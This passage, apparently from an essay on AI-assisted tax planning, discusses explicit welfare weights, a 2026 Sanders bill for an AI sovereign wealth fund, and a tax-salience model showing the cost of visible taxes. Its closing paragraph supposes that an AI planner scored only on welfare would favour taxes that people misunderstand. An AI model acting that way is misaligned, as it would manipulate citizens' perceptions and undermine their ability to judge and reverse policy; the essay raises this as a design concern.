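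A developer can reduce both risks by supplying no default, so that the program won't run until a named official has entered an objective. The program could also print the welfare weights implied by each schedule it recommends. These steps make it harder for the developer, or anyone else, to set the weights unnoticed, though they don't give the developer any authority over them.

### Explicit weights or a compromise without them?

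The main argument for writing weights down is that people can then dispute them. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organization that supported the US revision, cites a 2019 proposal to restrict who could get food benefits. The official analysis recorded billions of dollars in cuts only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, a method in which a dollar lost by a family that needs it for food is canceled out by a dollar saved by the Treasury. With a weight of 2.6 on the family's dollar, the analysis would have shown a large loss, and the administration would have had to defend the cut or the weight.

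Publishing the numbers also lets people see inconsistencies. Anyone can compare the two UK documents and ask why the Treasury uses 1.3 in one and 1.0 in the other.

A comment on the draft US guidance from the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) argues that a weighting formula would over time replace judgment and could not capture the nuances of individual rules. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects that the guidance moved policy analysis away from efficiency and toward redistribution. To apply weights, an agency also has to know which income groups pay for a rule and which benefit. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difficulty of modeling this. The UK requirement to show weighted and unweighted results together partly answers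 the concern that a formula would replace judgment, since ministers still have to decide how to interpret the difference.

A deeper objection is that a vote on *γ* asks legislators to settle disagreements about principle that they could otherwise leave unresolved. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in the 1990s that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular outcome, which he called an "incompletely theorized agreement". Suppose three legislators support a grant of $1,000 per child. One wants to reduce poverty, another thinks every child has an equal claim on the nation's wealth, and the third expects healthier children to become more productive workers. If they voted on *γ*, they might choose 2, 0.5 and 0, and at least two of them would lose. If they voted on the grant instead, all three would get what they want without conceding a principle.

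This is a good reason not to make legislators agree on a number before they can pass a tax. But their agreement covers only the grant. If a recession cuts revenue and the government can afford only $700 per child, one legislator may want to protect the poorest families and another to cut every grant equally. An AI planner that compares thousands of schedules must constantly handle such cases, and an agreement about one policy is not enough to resolve them.

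Legislators could instead give the planner limits they all accept, such as no tax increase for households with incomes below $30,000 and a top rate of at most 50%, and vote on the schedule it returns. The planner would still need an objective to choose among the schedules within those limits. But the objective matters less as the limits get tighter, and legislators can reject the final schedule for reasons the objective left out.

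### An AI wealth fund with a rule for sharing

Lawmakers can also set a distribution rule without any welfare weights. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue hand over half their stock to a public fund. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value, minus running costs.

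Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people.

An equal payment is easy to understand and to check. A payment of $1,000 raises a $20,000 income by 5% and an $80,000 income by 1.25%. But a planner that had any aversion to inequality and could direct the money at no cost would give all of it to the poorer person. The bill bases its case for sharing on ownership. It describes AI as a public resource built from humanity's collective knowledge, and equal owners receive equal dividends whether or not they are poor.

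The bill's text is less definite than the estimate. It says the money should go to direct payments and to a decent standard of living for all, including health care, education and housing, "in such manner as Congress may provide." A later Congress could therefore pay everyone the same, pay only the poor, or spend the money on housing. The annual amount is also uncertain. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would come from company dividends because the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies are not yet profitable. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

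The bill gives other choices to a seven-member commission, which would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from lists that congressional leaders supply, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, could own no stock in the companies, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules do well on authorization and openness.

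But the commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill doesn't rank these goals. Suppose a company's plan would add $100 million to the fund's dividends and eliminate 1,000 jobs. If the extra dividends were shared equally, each person would gain about 30 cents. The commission's seven appointees would have to decide whether that is worth the lost jobs, so Congress would have left the choice of welfare weights to them.

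### What does an honest tax cost the poor?

People can judge and reverse a tax only if they notice it. In *Tax Salience*, Ashley Craig and Itai Sher study what a government gives up by making its taxes fully visible. In their model, a flat tax pays for equal grants, and people notice only a share *s* of the tax rate. If the rate is 50% and *s* is 0.8, people choose how much to work as if the rate were 40%. A government can lower *s* by relying on sales taxes, by withdrawing benefits as earnings rise instead of openly taxing those earnings, or by splitting one tax into several.

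People who underestimate a tax work more than is best for them. A small mistake hardly hurts them, but the extra revenue raises everyone's grant. Slightly concealing a fully visible tax, without changing its rate, therefore makes everyone better off.

The example below applies the model to two people who would earn $20,000 and $80,000 without taxes. The elasticity is 0.25, and a utilitarian planner with logarithmic utility chooses the rate. The last three rows subtract the burden of work from consumption.

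| | People notice 80% of the tax | People notice all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Best tax rate | 52% | 43% |
| Grant | $22,700 | $18,600 |
| Poorer person | $29,100 | $26,600 |
| Richer person | $48,100 | $50,500 |
| Average | $38,600 | $38,500 |

Full visibility costs the poorer person $2,500, while the average hardly changes. Craig and Sher prove that, at the planner's best tax rate, greater visibility always reduces equality but can raise or lower the average. When people respond more strongly to a tax, each step toward equality reduces output more, so the planner redistributes less and avoids some of that loss.

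Craig and Sher treat honesty as a second goal beside utilitarian welfare, without saying how much equality should be given up for it. They look for policies that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. A fully visible tax is one of these policies, even though it violates the Pareto principle. Someone who believes that citizens must be able to see what they are paying can accept this violation, much as a believer in fair trials accepts that some guilty people go free.

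An AI planner scored only on welfare would not accept lower welfare to keep taxes visible. If it can choose how much to rely on less visible taxes, it will prefer the ones people misunderstand. Changing the weights on different people's dollars would not prevent this, because the objection is to how the government treats taxpayers, not to who gains. The designer would have to allow only taxes that people can readily see, or add visibility as a separate goal.
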